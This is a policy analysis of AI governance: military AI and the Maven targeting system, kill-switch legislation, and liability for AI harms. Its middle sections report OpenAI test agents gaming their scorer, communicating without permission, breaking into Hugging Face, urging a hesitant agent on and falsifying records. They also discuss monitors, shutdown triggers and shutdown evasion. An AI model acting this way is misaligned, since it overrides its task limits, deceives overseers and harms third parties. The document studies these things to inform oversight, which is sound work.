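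The experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Swiss view has some merit, because the previous mandate covered only elements of an instrument. But the United States and Russia still have vetoes and could cut the next text as they cut the last one.

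Supporters could write a treaty outside the convention, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty could be much stricter, but the main military powers would probably stay out. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, which never joined it.

Voluntary declarations are losing support too. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed principles for military AI at a 2024 summit in Seoul, but only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit signed its agreement, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one in 2024. The United States objected that the resolution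 could lead to global governance of the technology.

### Human control of nuclear launch

The nuclear powers have found it easier to promise human control over nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use them. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Russia joined neither statement.

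Outsiders cannot verify these promises, but states have good reason to keep them because few leaders would want a machine to start a nuclear war without their approval. The 2022 commitment is better worded because it also covers the information that reaches the leader. A president with ten minutes to respond to a false warning from an AI system is formally in control but may still make a catastrophic decision.

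In September 1983, a Soviet satellite early-warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, and because ground radar showed nothing. If AI had combined the satellite and radar data into a single confident warning, he would have had less reason to doubt it.

### Maven and the school in Minab

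The 2026 war on Iran tested human control at much greater speed. Maven, a system now supplied by the American software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. It began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. *Newsweek*'s November 2026 article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab.

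Press reports citing US officials attribute the deaths to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir denies that there is evidence of a fault in its software, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (*Outlook India*, September). The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Until it does, outsiders cannot establish whether or how AI contributed to the deaths.

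Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude played in the Minab strike.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but the time available to review each target depends on how many teams worked in parallel and how many targets, if any, planners had approved before the war. Fifty teams working around the clock could spend 72 minutes on each target. Five teams with no earlier planning would have about seven minutes. The phrase "a human makes the final decision" would be true in either case, so it doesn't indicate how much review a target received.

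Giving reviewers more time would not necessarily help. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. If reviewers can look at recent images and catch 90% of the errors, two wrong targets remain. If they see only the outdated file that caused the errors, they may approve all 20, however long they spend. People also tend to trust a computer's recommendation, a habit called automation bias, which the December draft asks states to reduce.

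A promise that a human will decide guarantees that someone can be held responsible, but it does not guarantee an independent check on the AI system's choice of target. For that, reviewers would need to know how old the evidence is, consult a source the system has not used, and be able to reject a target without harming their careers. Armies could also record how long each review takes and how often reviewers reject a target, since reviews that almost never end in rejection are probably a formality.

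A treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover any of this. If a person approves each target, Maven falls outside the experts' definition, even if the approval takes seconds. Rules on AI that recommends targets would have to come from elsewhere, such as national military policy. The 2023 US policy on autonomous weapons includes several safeguards like those cut from the UN text. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, but according to Tan, no new version was public by late September.

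### Conditions in developers' contracts

A developer can prohibit certain military uses of its model in its contract with an army. These terms take effect immediately and don't need the agreement of other states.

Anthropic tried to limit how the US defence department used its AI model, Claude. The department had given Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, and early in 2026 it demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons.

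On 27 February, after Anthropic refused to give way, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the defence department six months to phase them out. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

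OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. The published wording allows all lawful uses but bars OpenAI's AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. The limit therefore depends partly on a policy that the department writes and is now revising. OpenAI responded to this concern by saying that the contract refers to the rules as they stood at the time, so a court might have to decide how much protection the clause gives.

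The war on Iran began the day after Trump's order. Anthropic's exceptions would not have kept Claude out of Maven, because a system that leaves the final decision to a person is not fully autonomous. Amodei's uncertainty about Minab also shows how hard it is for a company to enforce its terms. Armies use these models on classified networks, where the developer may see little of what the models do.

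An army can usually find another supplier if one refuses. Google gave up its work on Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested, and the project continued without it. Contract terms limiting use are still worth having, since replacing a supplier takes time and a public refusal starts a debate. But a government can punish a company for setting such terms, whereas it would have to follow them if Congress wrote them into military procurement law.

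### Export controls

Governments also try to keep military AI from their rivals. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export AI chips above set performance limits to China, as well as much of the equipment for making them. But in December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a chip far above the earlier limits, if the government received 25% of the revenue.

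Export controls on chips can slow the training of frontier models, but they do much less to prevent autonomous weapons. A program that recognises vehicles from a drone's camera can run on a cheap chip inside the drone, and a small team can train it on ordinary graphics cards. Even when the controls work, they restrict only foreign buyers and don't limit the exporting country's own army.

China proposed its own AI export controls on 16 October 2026. The draft list covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model abroad. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future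 of Chinese AI* adds that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

The draft has large gaps if its purpose is to keep AI out of weapons. It does not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface, and it exempts technology already made public in papers or open-source releases. A foreign army could therefore download a published Chinese model and adapt it without a licence. The list would probably do more to keep unpublished Chinese know-how from competitors than to limit military use.

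## Stopping a system that acts outside control

To stop a rogue AI system, people must notice what it is doing, have the authority and working technical means to stop it, and be able to reach every copy. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were running on the company's own computers, which is about the easiest case. OpenAI still took a month after an early security alert to shut down the last related model.

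### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran the tests in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what an agent can reach, and switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. It intended each agent to work alone.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release caused most of the damage.

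Many agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and instead of giving up, they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. They believed the program would check how they had obtained each answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the program made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

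Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and refused to take part. One hesitated, but went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to go. An operator therefore can't rely on objections from individual agents to restrain a large group.

METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. With more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, they delegated much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified small parts of its record. They did not examine how OpenAI responded, so the dates below come from OpenAI's own technical report.

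| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the hacking test, but those on call advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
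| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the test and discover the link to Hugging Face |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that it detected the intrusion with the help of AI, removed the attacker and informed law enforcement, all before it knew whose agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI, still unaware that its own agents had carried out the attack, asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data.

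### From an alert to a decision

OpenAI's monitoring worked at least partly on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to the right test and decided to let it continue. On 5 July, the leaders handling the next alert did not know how significant the agents' communication was, although another team had seen some of it in May. No one person had both complete information and a clear duty to stop the test.

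OpenAI has since changed its rules so that, for the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, because pausing an internal test is cheap. If a pause costs $200,000 and a break-in would cost $20 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in is above 1%.

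OpenAI also now monitors the written reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That test favours the system, because the company improved its monitors using what it had learned from this incident, and the next incident may look different.

Speed matters because the agents took less than 13 hours to go from a first foothold at Hugging Face to administrator-level access on several of its systems. OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases. A government that had to investigate and consult before issuing an order would probably have acted too late, so official powers are mainly useful when a company can't or won't act, or when the danger lasts for days.

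American state law did not clearly require OpenAI to report the incident. Arnold and Llerena point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that the break-in may not meet the conditions on deception in California's SB 53, and that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way. According to Mission Local, a Californian emergency-services official told legislators in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

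### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill on shutting down AI systems. The draft is dated 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the break-in, which may explain why the bill does not fit the incident well.

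The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. A company has duties if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Under the bill's text, a company must meet both the computing and revenue tests, though reports differ on how the two combine.

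The revenue test could leave out the newest models. If "such technology" means one particular model, a model released in January 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so the bill would not cover it until 2028. If the phrase means all of a company's large models, this gap would not arise. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year, and could use those updates to settle the question.

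It is also unclear whether the bill covers models that a company uses only internally. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes it as covering only systems offered to others. But the text defines a covered system by its computing cost alone, so a company that qualifies through its public products might also have duties for its unreleased models. Congress should state that these duties apply to unreleased models, since one caused most of the trouble in July.

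A covered company would have to be able to

- stop the model from running
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down altogether.

It would also have to report incidents within 15 days. In writing the detailed rules, the secretary would have to consider a graduated approach, which might begin with slowing the model or disabling one of its abilities. The list of capabilities does not mention stopping training, which OpenAI needed to do in July. It also does not mention keeping a record of every copy, and the version OpenAI found on 29 July suggests that such a record would have helped.

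### Triggers with and without harm

The secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend
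- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.

Only the last of these requires harm to have occurred. It is the easiest to apply, because a court can count deaths and losses, but it comes too late to prevent the first disaster. Investigators may also need weeks to establish that an AI system caused the deaths.

The other three triggers could allow officials to act before anyone is hurt. Evading shutdown is the best of the four because it is fairly specific, has few innocent explanations, and threatens the means people would need to stop the system if it later became dangerous. The bill's examples of loss of control also include a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Detecting this could give a company time to stop the model before a copy leaves the company's systems.

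The general definition of loss of control is too broad, however. It covers an agent that cheats on a programming task, because the agent is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. If a company's agents completed 10 million tasks a day and cheated on one in every 100,000, the company would have 100 incidents a day to report. Most would be trivial, but each could in principle give the secretary grounds for an order. Limiting this trigger to serious conduct, such as breaking into other computers or disabling safeguards, would keep its value as an early warning.

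In another respect the triggers are too narrow, because they exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The July break-in began in a test, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied throughout. The government could reply that an attack on another company's servers is not part of any test. A better exclusion would cover only activity that stays inside the test environment.

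*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) also presents the bill as a response to events in June, when the Commerce Department used export law against two Anthropic models. But the problem in June was a reported method of bypassing the models' safeguards, which is not on the bill's list of incidents. If a criminal used such a method, the bill would probably allow an order only once people had died or losses had reached $100 million.

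### Orders, appeals and penalties

The secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary, and report to Congress.

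A company that disagreed with the order would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also take the order to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Obeying first is reasonable when an AI system may be attacking someone, but the bill sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for the order, so a mistaken order could last for months. It would be better if orders lapsed after, say, seven days unless a judge extended them.

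The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the higher penalty and keep running. A company that just met the revenue test, with $500 million a year, would take in about $1.4 million a day and could not. Against the largest companies, the power to have the attorney general ask a court to intervene is probably more useful than the penalties.

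In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on 18 November, wants to pass it before the current Congress ends in early January. If it does not pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The British proposal

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a similar power in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Alex Sobel's amendment* would allow regulations that give a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an AI security or operational emergency. The campaign group ControlAI says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it helped draft the proposal and that more than ten MPs from several parties supported it.

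The kill switch's trigger would be a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, so a minister would not have to wait for an incident. But operators would first receive notice and a justification, according to Okoone's *MPs propose establishing a legal “kill switch” for rogue AI systems*. Notice protects operators against arbitrary orders, but even one day's notice would be longer than the agents needed at Hugging Face.

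In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed his own version of a kill switch, calling it a "vital safety net" (ITPro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected the idea in September, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026, relaying a BBC report). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, also thought that a switch for one country would not work without the cooperation of AI providers (Monitor, *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence*).

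The government chose to seek information instead. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) describes a government clause from the same month that would give officials wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. These powers could help officials notice a problem, but officials would still need the authority to stop it.

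### Three systems to stop

The American bill orders a company to act, while the British amendment applies to a place. This difference matters most when the company has lost control of a copy of the system.

| System | AI Kill Switch Act | UK amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Model served from one company's data centres | Works if the company obeys | Works only for data centres in Britain |
| Stolen copy | Does not reach the thief | Works if officials can find the copy in a British data centre |
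| Open-weight model | Stops the developer's own service, but no downloaded copies | Stops copies in British data centres, but not those abroad or on private computers |

Both designs are adequate for a model that one company serves from its own data centres, if those data centres are in the right country. The British government's objection is sound for a model served from abroad, but weaker for one attacking British hospitals from a data centre in Britain, because switching it off there would help even if copies remained available elsewhere.

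A stolen copy is much harder to stop. A thief doesn't meet the American revenue test and would ignore an order anyway. The police could seize the computers, but would have to find them first. An AI system that had copied itself elsewhere would pose the same problem, and might also hide or make further copies. Protecting the weights beforehand is therefore more important than having the power to shut the system down afterwards.

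Nobody can shut down every copy of an open-weight model once its weights are published. The American bill is vague about how its shutdown duty applies to large companies that publish weights. Read strictly, a duty to be able to "shut down such technology" would stop them from publishing the weights of any covered model, because they could never recall the copies. Read leniently, it would require only that they can shut down their own service. Congress should openly decide which reading applies instead of leaving it to the secretary.

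OpenAI expects open models to soon match the abilities behind the July incident. If it is right, shutdown powers will apply to a shrinking share of dangerous systems, and potential targets will depend more on their own defences.

### The risks of a switch

False alarms are inevitable. Suppose a company monitors a million sessions a day and ten are dangerous. If its monitor catches all ten but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it will raise about 1,010 alarms, of which only about 1% are real. The company could suspend those 1,010 sessions while people investigated them, but it could not close the whole service for every alarm. A duty to be able to suspend single accounts may therefore be more useful than the duty to be able to shut everything down.

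Slowing a model down also gains time without losing the service. If the agents at Hugging Face had run at a tenth of their speed, the 13 hours they needed might have become more than five days. Slowing a model works less well when a few actions can do the damage, such as giving instructions for a weapon.

Hospitals and utilities could suffer badly if a model they depend on became unavailable. The American bill asks the secretary to consider this risk and suggests switching them to a backup or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version is a sensible replacement if it is safe, but it may have the same fault. The released model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the July attack, although without its usual safeguards. Hospitals and utilities therefore need a way to work without the model, and should practise it before an emergency.

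Defenders also need backup AI models in case they lose access to commercial ones. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish it from hacking. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. A shutdown order could also leave other victims unable to use commercial models, so organisations that run important networks should keep a capable model of their own ready.

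Some critics fear political abuse. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab* (Charles, 2026) warns in its full headline that the American bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". This is exaggerated, because the secretary would need an incident, would have to report to Congress and could be challenged in court. But the bill's broad definition of loss of control would make it easy to find an incident at a company the government disliked. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic earlier in the year suggests this danger is real. A narrower definition and automatic expiry would reduce it.

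The remaining objection is that attackers could gain control of the switch and turn off a service that thousands of organisations rely on. The bill reduces this risk by ordering companies to act instead of giving the government its own switch. Companies could also require two people to approve a full shutdown. An attacker might still provoke a shutdown by making a model misbehave, which is another reason to begin with narrow measures.

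A company should also run its shutdown controls on separate equipment that no AI model can reach. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. If the shutdown controls had been in that cluster, the agents might have been able to disable them.

Regular drills would test whether these measures work. An inspector could name a model without warning, ask the company to stop every copy, and measure how long it took and how many copies the company missed. This could reveal forgotten copies before an emergency. The American bill does not mention drills, but the secretary could probably require them as part of the duty to maintain a shutdown capability.

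## Liability and insurance as advance incentives

Officials use shutdown powers only once something has gone wrong, but the prospect of a lawsuit can influence a company earlier, while it is still deciding how to test or release a model. Suppose that spending $3 million on better isolation for a test would cut the chance of an accident from 10% to 5%, and that the accident would cost outsiders $100 million. The isolation would save outsiders $5 million on average, but the company has a financial reason to buy it only if it expects to pay for the accident. Because this expectation affects the company's decision in advance, liability can work even if the accident never happens.

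### When the threat of a lawsuit works

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits with safety rules as ways to control accident risk. He considered whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, whether companies or officials know more about the risk, and how much each system costs to run.

A frontier developer could pay for most accidents but not for a catastrophe. Suppose a company has $50 billion and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. A precaution that halved this chance would save society $500 million on average, but it would save the company only $2.5 million, because the company can't lose more than it has. It would therefore refuse to spend even $10 million on the precaution.

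A developer may also escape a lawsuit because no one can trace the harm to its model. If a terrorist makes a pathogen with a model's advice, investigators may never learn which model was used, or that one was used at all. Agents are hard to trace too, because they can copy themselves, split up and work in groups that use several models. In July, OpenAI did not know for several days that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. *How to Count AIs*, a law article, argues that the law must tie every action by an AI to a human or company that can answer for it.

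The case for liability is strongest when a company understands its risks better than officials do. Officials will then struggle to write good rules, but the threat of damages gives the company a reason to use what it knows. Frontier developers know their own models best. However, intelligence agencies may know more about who is trying to steal or misuse those models, and nobody understands the models well enough to be sure what they will do.

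Lawsuits have the advantage of needing courts only when someone is hurt, but each case is expensive. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money awarded in American injury cases. Under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries, which replaces most lawsuits, they receive about 85%.

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) shows that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because officials lack information when they set rules, and some injurers can't pay for the harm they cause or are never sued. For frontier AI, this suggests relying on lawsuits for ordinary accidents and on rules for catastrophes.

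### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a company pays for the harm its activity causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was.

Negligence is difficult to prove against an AI developer. The victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and not building the system does not count as one under current American law, as the law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. If nobody knows how to make a certain kind of model reliable, a developer can follow the best existing practice, cause serious harm and not be liable for negligence.

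*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) shows that the choice between these two rules also affects how much of a risky activity companies undertake. Suppose releasing a model would earn a company $100 million but, even after every reasonable precaution, cause outsiders $150 million of harm on average. Under negligence, a company that takes those precautions pays nothing for the harm, so it releases the model. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $50 million, so it holds the model back.

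Strict liability can also stop a release that would benefit society. If the same model brought outsiders $200 million of benefits that the company could not charge for, society would gain $150 million overall from its release, but the company would still expect a loss. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that governments should reward such benefits directly, through grants or prizes, rather than let companies impose risks on others. That would be the better policy if governments could identify the benefits and pay for them promptly, which they often can't.

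American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and carry a high risk even when people are careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil cites blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger as examples. Courts could add frontier AI to the list, but they might hesitate to call a product with hundreds of millions of users uncommon. The case for strict liability is stronger for training and testing a new frontier model, which only a few companies do.

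Makers of defective products also face strict liability in the United States, although whether software counts as a product is still disputed. Victims can initially plead both strict product liability and negligence, as Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) does.

### Europe's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if the company refuses, or if a defect is likely but the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

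This should help people injured by faulty AI products, but it will do little about attacks and loss of control. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used solely for work, or loss of data not used for work, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use the directive. The directive covers products on the market, so it would probably not apply to an unreleased research model like the one that caused most of the damage in July. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

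In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to fill part of this gap. It would have covered claims based on fault, including claims by businesses. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a company's breach of its duties had caused the AI system to do harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims whose claims fall outside the product rules must therefore rely on national laws, which differ between member states.

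### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

Weil accepts that no court could make a company pay for a catastrophe, so he would make it pay after smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. Courts would add punitive damages to the victim's compensation to account for the catastrophe the company had risked.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and tricks people into taking part. Each of the 100 participants suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

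That sum is right only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. Otherwise the damages have to be larger, to make up for the times when no accident occurs and the company pays nothing:

damages per accident = (chance of catastrophe × loss) ÷ chance of a smaller accident

Suppose a company's conduct carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss, for an expected loss of $1 billion. If the same conduct causes a smaller accident one time in 100, damages of $100 billion per accident would make the company pay the full $1 billion on average. But a company with $50 billion could pay only half of those damages.

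| Chance of a smaller accident | Damages needed per accident | What a company with $50 billion would pay on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | $500 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 trillion | $50 million |

The scheme therefore depends on revealing accidents being fairly common. When they are rare, inability to pay becomes a problem again. Even then, the company in the middle row would face a charge of $500 million, whereas the threat of a lawsuit after the catastrophe would cost it only $5 million on average. The proposal can thus improve a company's behaviour even if the company can't pay in full.

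When several victims sue, the court has to divide the sum. Weil gives the rule in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. A victim's punitive damages are

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)

N is the expected loss from uninsurable catastrophes. C<sub>P</sub> is the victim's compensation, and C<sub>T</sub> is all the compensable harm the company could have expected to cause. E<sub>P</sub> measures how closely the victim's injury is connected to the catastrophic risk, and E<sub>A</sub> is the average of this measure over all compensable harms. For example, E<sub>P</sub> is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%.

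The last fraction is meant to keep companies from preventing only embarrassing accidents while leaving the larger danger untouched. Damages would be high for an injury from an AI system that deceived its overseers and low for one from an ordinary arithmetic error.

A jury could easily get C<sub>T</sub> wrong. In the example above, if the accident does $10 million of harm to one victim, C<sub>T</sub> is 1% of that, or $100,000, and the formula gives damages of $100 billion. Weil suggests that juries could in practice look at the harm the system has actually done. C<sub>T</sub> would then be $10 million and the damages would be only $1 billion, so the company would bear a hundredth of the risk it had created.

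Estimating N is much harder. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the damages in the example are $1 trillion by the first estimate and $10 billion by the second. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, before any accident has shown them how the system fails. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers detailed regulation. But a jury has to name a figure, while a regulator can choose a precaution that would be sensible across the whole range, such as isolating a test properly.

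American law would also have to change. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and no court has based them on a disaster that didn't occur. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route, but a statute could not override constitutional limits. In 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation. In Weil's clinical trial example they are 200 times the compensation, and in the $100 billion example they are 10,000 times.

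### What insurance can add

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance before they train or deploy an advanced system, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. A company could not go ahead unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough money instead. It would therefore face a cost before release, rather than only after harm occurs, even if its executives think the danger is imaginary. An insurer may also inspect the company and charge less for better safeguards.

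Compulsory insurance would make the most difference to small developers. A start-up with $100 million can lose at most that amount from a $10 billion accident, but a $10 billion policy would pay the victims, and the premium would reflect most of the risk. For a company with $50 billion facing a $100 billion judgment, the same policy would raise the money available to only $60 billion.

Insurers, like developers, have no financial reason to prevent losses beyond what they would have to pay. An insurer that can lose at most $10 billion has no more financial reason to prevent a $10 trillion catastrophe than a $10 billion accident. Insurers also price policies from past claims, and there are none for a catastrophe of this kind. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic warned investors in November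 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Combining compulsory insurance with Weil's punitive damages also poses a legal problem, because California, where several frontier developers are based, generally forbids insurers to cover punitive damages.

One way to make insurance available is to limit what a developer can owe. The United States did this for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped operators' liability and required them to insure up to the cap. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours strict but limited liability, borne by the developer alone, for a narrow set of catastrophic AI accidents. Weil objects that a cap leaves the public to bear the worst losses. He thinks that was tolerable for nuclear plants, which engineers know how to run safely, but not for AI. A cap makes sense if the aim is to compensate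 victims reliably, but it weakens developers' incentive to prevent the most damaging accidents.

A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier AI companies cover any harm that a competitor caused but could not pay for, each in proportion to its own riskiness. If a company with $40 billion caused $100 billion of harm, a competitor with a quarter of the other companies' combined risk would owe $15 billion. This would give companies a strong reason to watch one another, and they understand the technology better than most insurers do. But the proposal suggests estimating riskiness partly from computing power and revenue, which do not measure how careful a company is. A large, careful company could therefore owe the most for harm caused by a reckless rival.

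### California sues OpenAI

The largest legal test so far is California's lawsuit over the July break-in. On 16 November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. He brought the case under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares. The suit does not rely on ordinary negligence or strict liability.

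The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the agents' attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and unpredictable, removed safeguards for the test, used a flawed testing environment and missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told the state's investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

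The foreseeability argument could apply well beyond this case. AI companies publish long accounts of how their models might deceive, hack or escape, which makes it hard for them to claim later that they could not have foreseen such harm. This gives them a reason to act on their own warnings, but also to publish fewer of them. Laws that require disclosure, such as California's SB 53, limit how much companies can withhold.

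The state wants court orders that would end the alleged practices and remove the danger, as well as restitution and the surrender of any profits from the violations. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Each of the two defendants would owe $200,000 if the court counted eighty incidents, but $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled customers.

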